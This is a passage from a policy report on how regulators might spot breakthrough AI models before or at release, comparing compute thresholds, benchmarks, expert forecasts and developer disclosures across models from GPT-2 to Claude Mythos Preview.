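Commercial interest is harder to dismiss, because AI company leaders benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Todd replies that the leaders have been closer to the truth than most people. By his estimate, what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months, so some developments still took three times as long as predicted. His conclusion also supports his own argument, made in early 2025, that human-level AI might arrive by 2030.

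A panel that excluded everyone with a commercial interest would lose the people most likely to foresee a new method. In November 2024 some OpenAI staff probably knew enough about o3 to see that outsiders' forecasts for FrontierMath were far too low. LEAP includes industry professionals, who made up 57 of the 277 experts in its second survey. Organisers can limit the risk of bias by publishing each group's answers separately and scoring them, since a company that exaggerates on questions with clear answers will build up a poor record. But scoring can't make employees reveal their employer's secrets, and an employee who knows about an unreleased method may be unable to forecast honestly without disclosing it.

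## What can regulators learn from the developers?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For those seven months, OpenAI's staff could use the model while almost everyone else had to guess what it could do. A regulator who knew what OpenAI knew would have had more warning than public benchmarks or outside forecasters could give. Developers share some of this knowledge voluntarily, and a few laws now require them to share more.

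### What developers know before release

Developers start learning about a model while it is still training, by comparing its pretraining loss curve with those of much smaller test models. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems, but found some other abilities hard to predict. Engineers can tell early that a run is going unusually well, but they can't foresee everything the model will be able to do.

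Developers also test models privately and watch how their own staff use them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished evidence behind a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. That evidence included tests of AI research skills, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of employees who used the models.

Employees' impressions are the weakest of these. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and allowed AI tools on a random half of them. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. METR (2026) therefore put little weight on Anthropic's survey, which was also small and offered only coarse answers. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other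 evidence, including its own tests.

### How the information reaches a government

| Route | What a government gets | When | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Evidence that a model meets the legal test for systemic risk | Within two weeks of the developer knowing that it does or will | Yes |
| Requests from the EU's AI Office | Documents, or access to the model | When the office asks | Yes |
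| Testing by the American and British institutes | Access to the model | Usually shortly before release | No |
| SB 53 reports on internal use | Summaries of the developer's own risk assessments | Every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets | Yes, for large developers |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever an employee knows and can prove | Any time | No |

The EU rule gives the earliest official warning. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two-week notification period can start when a developer learns that its model *will* meet the test. Developers allocate compute in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. But the notification only has to show that the model meets the test, so it may contain little more than a compute total.

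The duty also covers a model below the 10^25 threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models. The developer then has to assess its own model and report the result without being asked.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules through its AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says that in the previous year the office had received information from developers and discussed their safety practices with them.

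The AI Office has few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. A regulator also has to know what to ask for. Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that EU law required developers to report that incident but may not require them to report future ones.

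The law is least clear about models that a developer uses only internally, the stage at which early information would be most valuable. The act's preamble suggests that its duties don't apply to a model used only for internal processes, provided that those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. But Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies shouldn't assume a model is exempt from the act just because they never released it.

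Documents can also hide choices that change a result. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI counted the model's refusals of dangerous tasks as successes, assuming that it could have done them. A model that completes 40 of 100 such tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30 would score 70% under this rule, but 40% if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI made a cautious choice and disclosed it, but nothing obliges other developers to do either. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where such choices arise, so that officials can compare companies.

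### Designating a model below the compute threshold

The European Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. The criteria, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of weights, the training data, the training compute, benchmark results, how independently the model can act, and how many people use it. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission's preliminary view is that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents.

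These criteria are broad enough to cover a paradigm-shifting model trained with little compute, or the next ChatGPT. But officials can count users only after release, and for the other criteria they depend on information from the developer or on their own tests.

A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but it must first have grounds for suspicion. Its members will mostly find those grounds in published results, so an alert is more likely after a release than before one.

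The European Commission doesn't appear to have used its power to designate models below the threshold yet, although this is the EU's main safeguard against a missed model. Its *AI Act* page names no such models, and it doesn't seem to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported on an internal document that gave low priority to further rules on the designation criteria.

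### Government testing before release

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. The institute has worked closely with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, and in late 2024 the two tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release.

The o1 tests are a useful trial of this route because o1 was one of the first reasoning models. It solved 45% of 40 cybersecurity challenges, while the best of the other models solved 35%. The testers saw a clear improvement, but someone reading only those scores would not have guessed that the whole industry was about to adopt the method. The early version, o1-preview, had already been public for almost three months, so the tests gave no warning of the new method.

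A voluntary arrangement can lapse just when it is needed. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give the British institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but the British government had no say in them.

### Internal use and whistleblowers

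SB 53 covers internal use more directly than the EU's rules do. Developers above the law's revenue threshold must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state keeps these summaries confidential. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the potential for a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that used a completely new method but raised no such concern might never appear in a summary. Developers need not publish a transparency report until they release the model.

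Employees can speak to regulators at any time, and they know about methods as well as risks. SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The AI Office has its own confidential reporting tool, which 高 lists alongside complaint forms for the public and for companies that build on other companies' models.

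The reports about Q* suggest that a developer's staff could warn of a new kind of model months before its release. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a discovery called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics. Other journalists disputed that the board had received the letter. In 2024 Reuters linked Q* to the project that became o1. OpenAI released a preview of o1 that September, ten months after the first report. A regulator that had followed up that report would have had more lead time for reasoning models than any benchmark provided. But it would have had little basis for distinguishing Q* from the many other rumours about AI laboratories, and no power to demand the results.

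### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In the most thorough test of what outsiders can learn, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. Anthropic provided internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute allocation, headcount and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, as well as forecasts for a future model.

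METR chose its own methods and wrote its own conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither sought nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. One of the most useful facts was the date on which each model became available to most employees, which let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

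METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

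METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. Nobody can observe that pace, and METR called its judgement substantially uncertain.

Mowshowitz compares the 1.9 with an earlier estimate of about 1.7, made without the most recent internal models. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. But Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the explanation that capability jumped only once, with the Mythos models. The investigation also changed the view of METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration.

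Readers could not check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR, Anthropic made them because the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The AI Office might have more success, because it can demand any information it needs to assess whether a company is complying with the act. It is less clear that this power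 covers the pace of a company's research. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report.

METR also compared what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its August risk report, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the unpublished version, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the company's own figures that one of its leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

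The public statement was literally true, but it understated the acceleration. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for AI that greatly speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this assessment on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after 15 July.

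### Reasons to understate and to overstate

Developers have several reasons to play down a new model. Crossing a threshold can bring legal duties or delay a release under the company's own policy. Details of a new method would help competitors, and news of a dangerous ability may frighten customers or draw political attention.

But a developer also gains from seeming to be ahead, because impressive claims attract investors, staff and press coverage. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing for what could be the largest ever sale of shares to the public. Some investors would take a finding of faster progress as good news. METR takes no payment for its work, which removes one source of bias, but it accepts free use of the companies' models and needs their permission to return.

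Sincere warnings from developers can also be false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Which incentive dominates probably depends on where the company is speaking. Anthropic chose the lower description in a formal risk report, where the number was relevant to its own thresholds. A month later, Amodei cited AI's growing role in building AI as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. A regulator should therefore give more weight to statements that go against the company's interests, such as an admission that it has crossed a threshold, than to claims that a model falls just short of one. When a company claims a model falls just short, the regulator should ask for the number behind the claim.

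Penalties for false statements help only partly, because a prosecutor would struggle to win a case over a difference as small as that between 1.97 and 2. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and the EU can fine a developer that answers a request with misleading information.

Regulators could instead check what developers tell them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and judged that the best existing practice reaches only the lowest. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit. METR's team went further than most previous reviewers, but it still relied on data that Anthropic selected or agreed to provide.

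### How much lead time access adds

How much regulators can learn before a release depends on how long the developer uses the model first and how quickly an outsider can assess it. Suppose employees start using a model 13 weeks before release. An investigation as long as METR's would take 11 weeks, leaving two weeks to act if it began on the first day. If the developer sends California a summary every 13 weeks, the summary could arrive at any point in that period. On average, the state would hear about the model roughly six and a half weeks before release, and only if the company had already assessed the risk. An evaluator already working inside the company could use nearly all 13 weeks.

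Some arrangements are moving towards giving outsiders access to developers' internal systems. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's written report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal systems like that of its own employees. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, which would give a public authority the same access without needing an invitation.

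Standing access of this kind would probably add one to several months of warning about an individual model, and more about a new method, because researchers try methods on small models first. Occasional access adds much less. METR's report appeared about a year after the acceleration it measured had begun. It gave the public a better explanation of a trend that was already partly visible in released models. Most of the evidence that might have shown where the trend was heading was redacted.

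## Would these signals have worked on past AI models?

Studies of compute thresholds, benchmarks and forecasts mostly use different models, so it is hard to see where the signals would have agreed. This section compares the signals across seven cases. GPT-3, ChatGPT, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 (counted together) and Claude Mythos Preview all changed what came after them. GPT-2 drew a warning and GPT-4.5 had a huge budget, but both changed much less. For each case, the section covers training compute relative to 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, benchmark results at release, what experts and investors said in the first weeks, and when regulators responded.

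The legal thresholds date from 2023 or later, so for older models the question is whether today's rules would have flagged them. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed the training compute for ChatGPT or any later model discussed here, so those figures are estimates, mostly from Epoch AI.

### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in the May 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The model had 175 billion weights, and OpenAI reported that training took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That was about 165 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-2, released the year before, but only about a thirtieth of the EU's later threshold.

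Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a language model further for each new task. GPT-3 could attempt a task after reading a few worked examples in the request itself. Its scores were uneven. It correctly answered 71% of a set of trivia questions, more than models that had been trained for that test and also answered from memory. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. People could tell its short news articles from human ones only 52% of the time. A regulator looking for record scores would have found a few among many mediocre results. The important change was that one model could attempt all these tasks without extra training, which no single score measured.

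Experts disagreed about GPT-3. In July 2020, as developers were posting demonstrations online, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the hype was "way too much". That August, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. In December, NeurIPS, which had accepted the transformer paper only as a poster, gave the GPT-3 paper one of its three best-paper awards.

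Regulators did not respond to GPT-3. The European Commission published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021, almost eleven months after the GPT-3 paper. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities. It placed strict duties on systems intended for listed high-risk purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and it required chatbots to tell people they were talking to a machine. It had no rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-3.

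EU governments noticed the gap in the draft AI Act before the public did. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was then chairing their negotiations, proposed an article on general-purpose systems that mostly exempted them from the Act. GPT-3 appeared about 30 months before ChatGPT. This was by far the longest warning regulators had in any of these cases, and they made little use of it.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". It had adapted the chatbot from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which finished training early that year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training the series took 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU threshold. OpenAI published no benchmark scores at the launch.

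Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel later reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. It passed a million users in five days. Altman warned in December that people should not rely on it for anything important. In January Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that its underlying techniques were not particularly innovative. He was right about the techniques, but his comment did not indicate what was about to happen in schools and offices.

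An outsider looking for precedents might have expected ChatGPT to fail. Two weeks before its release, Meta launched Galactica, a language model for helping scientists, and withdrew it within three days after critics showed that it invented facts. ChatGPT also invented facts, but people forgave it, probably because it was useful for many everyday jobs and easy to try.

Businesses understood the consequences sooner than governments. Within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google's managers had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search engine, according to *The New York Times*. On 6 December 2022, less than a week after the launch, EU governments agreed a position on the AI Act that would have extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the details to a later measure. The first forceful response by a regulator came four months after the launch, at the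 end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The authority objected on grounds of privacy and children's access, and let the service resume in late April. The European Parliament added duties for what it called foundation models that June, and negotiators settled on the 10^25 threshold in December.

None of the four checks would have picked out ChatGPT in advance. Tests of GPT-3.5, which was already available to developers, could have shown what ChatGPT would be able to do, but not how many people would want it.

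### o1 and DeepSeek

OpenAI's o1, released in preview on 12 September 2024, was surprising because of how it was trained. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used. If Epoch AI is right that OpenAI added reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, the total was probably about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold and below the American one. Most of that would have come from GPT-4o, which was already above the EU threshold, so a compute check would not have distinguished o1 from other large models.

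Benchmarks were a better signal. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 13% of the problems in a demanding school mathematics competition, o1-preview solved 57%, and the unreleased full version of o1 solved 83%. On the same day, it published a chart showing that the model's accuracy rose steadily as it used more compute on each answer. That chart was the best early evidence of a new way to make models more capable. The same announcement said that human judges did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks, so whether a regulator saw a jump depended on which tests it followed.

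Specialists understood the significance of the chart, but Altman wrote that o1 seemed more impressive on first use than after spending more time with it. Investors hardly reacted. Seventeen days after the preview, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and was stricter than the later SB 53. Without mentioning o1, he objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

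DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and published an unusually full account of its training. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula for training compute therefore gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or about a third of the EU threshold. The reinforcement learning that produced R1, released on 20 January 2025, added about a fifth.

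Neither model set a notable record. V3 scored roughly as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and R1 solved 79.8% of the mathematics competition problems, against 79.2% for o1. The models stood out for their low cost. A million tokens of output cost $2.19 with R1 and $60 with o1. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. That figure left out earlier experiments and the price of the chips. DeepSeek's report noted these exclusions, but many news stories did not.

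Specialists understood this quickly. On the day V3 appeared, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it a frontier-grade model trained on "a joke of a budget". Financial markets did not react until 27 January, 32 days after the cost figure was published. By then, DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, a loss of almost $600 billion and the largest any company had suffered in one day.

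The investors may also have been wrong. Many seem to have feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, but AI companies then spent more, and Nvidia's shares had fully recovered by the summer. A market fall can therefore be a sign that a model has surprised people without indicating what it will change.

Officials were focused on other issues when DeepSeek released V3 and R1. On 13 January, between the two releases, the US government published export controls on the weights of leading AI models. The controls covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and exempted published weights, so V3 was outside them on both counts. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app on 30 January, ten days after R1, and Taiwan and Australia soon barred it from government devices. All three acted because of where users' data went, which would have been a concern even if the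 model had been mediocre.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Officials responded to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, but the company had known for weeks that the model was unusual. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports early signs during training of very strong general capabilities. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement.

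The public learned of the model by accident. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. A draft announcement among them described a new tier of model that was larger than Anthropic's Opus models, expensive to run and "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft also warned that attackers would soon outpace defenders. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a model it considered a "step change".

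On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies that maintain important software so that they could repair their systems before other developers produced similar models. The software developer Willison (2026) accepted that reasoning the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

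#### Compute and benchmarks

Anthropic published no compute figure. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a speculative estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of about 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's total supply of chips, and describes this as roughly in line with the long-running growth of training compute. If the estimate is right, both legal thresholds would have flagged the model, but its compute would have given no reason to expect anything unusual for 2026.

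The benchmark results look very different depending on the comparison. These come from the system card:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Best rival score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing software) | 77.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 56.8% | 40.0% | 44.4% |
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 97.6% | 42.3% | 95.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.5% | 91.3% | 94.3% |

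The model scored 20 points higher than any other on the software test. In mathematics it more than doubled its predecessor's score, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already come close to that result. All the leading models scored close to the maximum on the science questions.

Anthropic also used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that progress had sped up by 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on where it placed the bend in the line. The uncertainty was wide because few benchmarks were hard enough for the new model. Forecasting AI Futures estimated from Anthropic's chart that the index rose about 8 points in the two months since Opus 4.6, a gain that had previously taken about six months. The 4.3 figure instead implies 8.6 months of progress in those two months. The model was therefore about four or about six and a half months ahead of the trend, and a regulator who flagged models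 at six months would have flagged it only on the higher estimate. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, was back on the old trend.

#### Cybersecurity

The clearest evidence came from new tests of hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, tested whether Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could turn flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning.

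Carlini and colleagues had not trained the model specifically for this, and attributed the ability to general gains in programming, reasoning and autonomy. A month earlier, the same team had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, so tests of the previous model gave almost no warning. Older benchmarks did not help either. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a security test on which forecasters had expected AI to score only 62% by the end of 2025.

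The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and this moderate gain was enough to raise the share of attempts that finished from zero to three in ten.

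AISI cautioned that its simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target. AISI may also have underrated the model, since it first tested an early version, according to a commenter on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version had finished the same attack six times in ten, and a second attack, which no model had completed before, three times in ten.

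#### Emergency meetings

On 7 April the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of the largest American banks at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk from the model and were protecting their systems. The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders three days later. *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an April email in which Canada's bank supervisor warned the banks' technology chiefs about Claude Mythos by name.

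The speed is easy to explain, since Anthropic had briefed senior American officials, including the government's cybersecurity agency, before the announcement, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (2026). Regulators learned about the model from its developer rather than by any detection method of their own, and everyone else learned about it from the leak.

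Formal rules came more slowly. Pape (2026) reports in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* that by 29 May the European Central Bank had told banks to speed up their repairs, but American regulators had still set no formal expectations. According to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned about the model in April without being able to examine it, and went at least three months without access.

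#### The sceptics

David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic was good at "scaring people" when it launched products. kuber.studio's *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026) noted that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 over "safety and security concerns", while others examined the technical results.

Sceptics most often cited *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, a study by Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells a rival tool for finding software flaws. Fort gave small, cheap models the code containing the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and reports that they recovered much of the same analysis. But their task was far easier than Mythos Preview's, because they received only the relevant piece of code, with hints about what was wrong. Even so, only one of the eight fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes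 a test in which Semgrep, another security company, gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models the right files without hints. None of them found either of the two flaws in the test.

The essay gives more weight to two other objections. The first is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was soon available to the public, did about as well as Mythos Preview on the British simulated attack and on most general hacking tests. However, on a benchmark of building attacks against the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Mythos Preview took full control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases and GPT-5.5 in one or two. The second is that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw when Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, had its code scanned. Stenberg called the publicity a marketing stunt. cURL is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, but Fort's company later found six more flaws in the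 same code.

Evidence from larger programs favours Anthropic. Firefox's developers fixed 271 flaws that the model had found, more than they had fixed from all sources in the previous 15 months. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws after a month. In a separate scan of open-source software, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious. They judged 90.6% of these to be real and 62.4% to be serious. By 22 May, maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

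Both sides have a commercial interest, so the results from Mozilla and the British institute are stronger evidence than either company's claims. The sceptics seem right that the model was not uniquely good at hacking in general, but wrong that its skill at finding and exploiting new flaws was ordinary. The difference mattered little to a bank regulator, since a rival model with similar skills only made the warning more urgent.

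By November the effects had reached ordinary suppliers. Wong (2026), in *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws*, reports that FIS, a bank software provider, had moved to monthly security updates and was more than doubling its cybersecurity spending. Anthropic later released a successor model in two versions, one for general use that blocks requests in risky fields and one without those blocks for a few trusted partners.

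### Two warnings that came to less

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was sincere, but the danger did not arrive. In February 2019 the company published only the smallest of four versions because it feared misuse. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the EU threshold. GPT-2 predicted text better than any earlier model on seven of eight standard datasets, without being trained on them specifically. Newspapers reported that the model might be too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

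The company published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after partners had studied each stage. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the full model's text 6.9 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.7 for the next largest version, so the final release added little to what was already public. Two graduate students at Brown University had also already built their own copy in August with about $50,000 worth of computing.

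GPT-2 was a false alarm about misuse, but it was an important step in research because GPT-3 had essentially the same design and was about a hundred times larger. A regulator looking for dangerous products would count flagging GPT-2 as a mistake, but one looking for new methods might count it as a success.

GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, is a clearer false alarm. OpenAI called it its largest model so far but did not disclose its training compute. Karpathy wrote that each half-point in OpenAI's version numbers stood for about ten times as much pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used roughly 2 × 10^26, which is above both legal thresholds.

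GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o but well behind OpenAI's small reasoning model, o3-mini. It scored 37% on a mathematics competition to o3-mini's 87%, and 71% on GPQA Diamond to o3-mini's 80%. Developers paid 15 to 30 times as much per token as they did for GPT-4o. Altman had warned on launch day that it would not "crush benchmarks". Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop offering the model to developers because a newer and much cheaper one performed about as well. Regulators did not react and had no reason to.

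### How the signals compare

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 / 10^26 | Benchmarks at release | Experts and markets in the first weeks | First official response | Main surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | No / no | A few records, many weak scores | Divided | None | Capability |
| ChatGPT | About 2.6 × 10^24 (estimate) | No / no | None published | OpenAI expected little; Google alarmed within three weeks | Italy, after four months | Interface |
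| o1 | Undisclosed; perhaps 4 × 10^25 | Probably / no | Large jump in mathematics and science | Specialists interested, investors calm | None | Way of training |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3.3 × 10^24, then about 4 × 10^24 | No / no | Level with the best | Specialists impressed within a day, markets after a month | Italy, ten days after R1 | Price |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Undisclosed; one guess is 10^27 | Probably / probably | Large jump in programming and hacking | Divided | United States, the same day | Capability |
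| GPT-2 | About 2 × 10^21 (estimate) | No / no | Records in predicting text | Developer alarmed, some researchers scornful | None | Capability |
| GPT-4.5 | Undisclosed; perhaps 2 × 10^26 | Probably / probably | Behind reasoning models | Mild disappointment | None | High price |

Of the five important cases, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have flagged o1 and Mythos Preview, and 10^26 only Mythos Preview. Both would also have flagged GPT-4.5, which is not one of the five. A threshold chosen in 2023 is a slightly unfair test of a model from 2020, and a fairer one is a tenth of the largest training run known at the time. On Epoch AI's estimates, that would have flagged GPT-3, GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT), o1 and probably Mythos Preview, and narrowly missed DeepSeek's model. But it would also have flagged dozens of forgotten models, and it would have flagged GPT-3.5 for its size,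 which had little to do with why ChatGPT mattered.

Benchmarks identified o1 and Mythos Preview as breakthroughs on the day of release, and correctly showed no breakthrough in GPT-4.5. They were useless for recognising ChatGPT's importance. For DeepSeek, they were informative only when scores were divided by price, which few official definitions of a frontier model would require.

Outside specialists did best when a developer had published how the model worked. They understood V3 a month before investors did, and OpenAI's chart revealed the o1 method at least four months before most people had heard of reasoning models. Developers badly misjudged ChatGPT's popularity and GPT-2's danger, but they were right about Mythos Preview. Staff had been using that model for six weeks before it was announced, and officials had warning for some of that time. The leak gave the public 12 days' warning.

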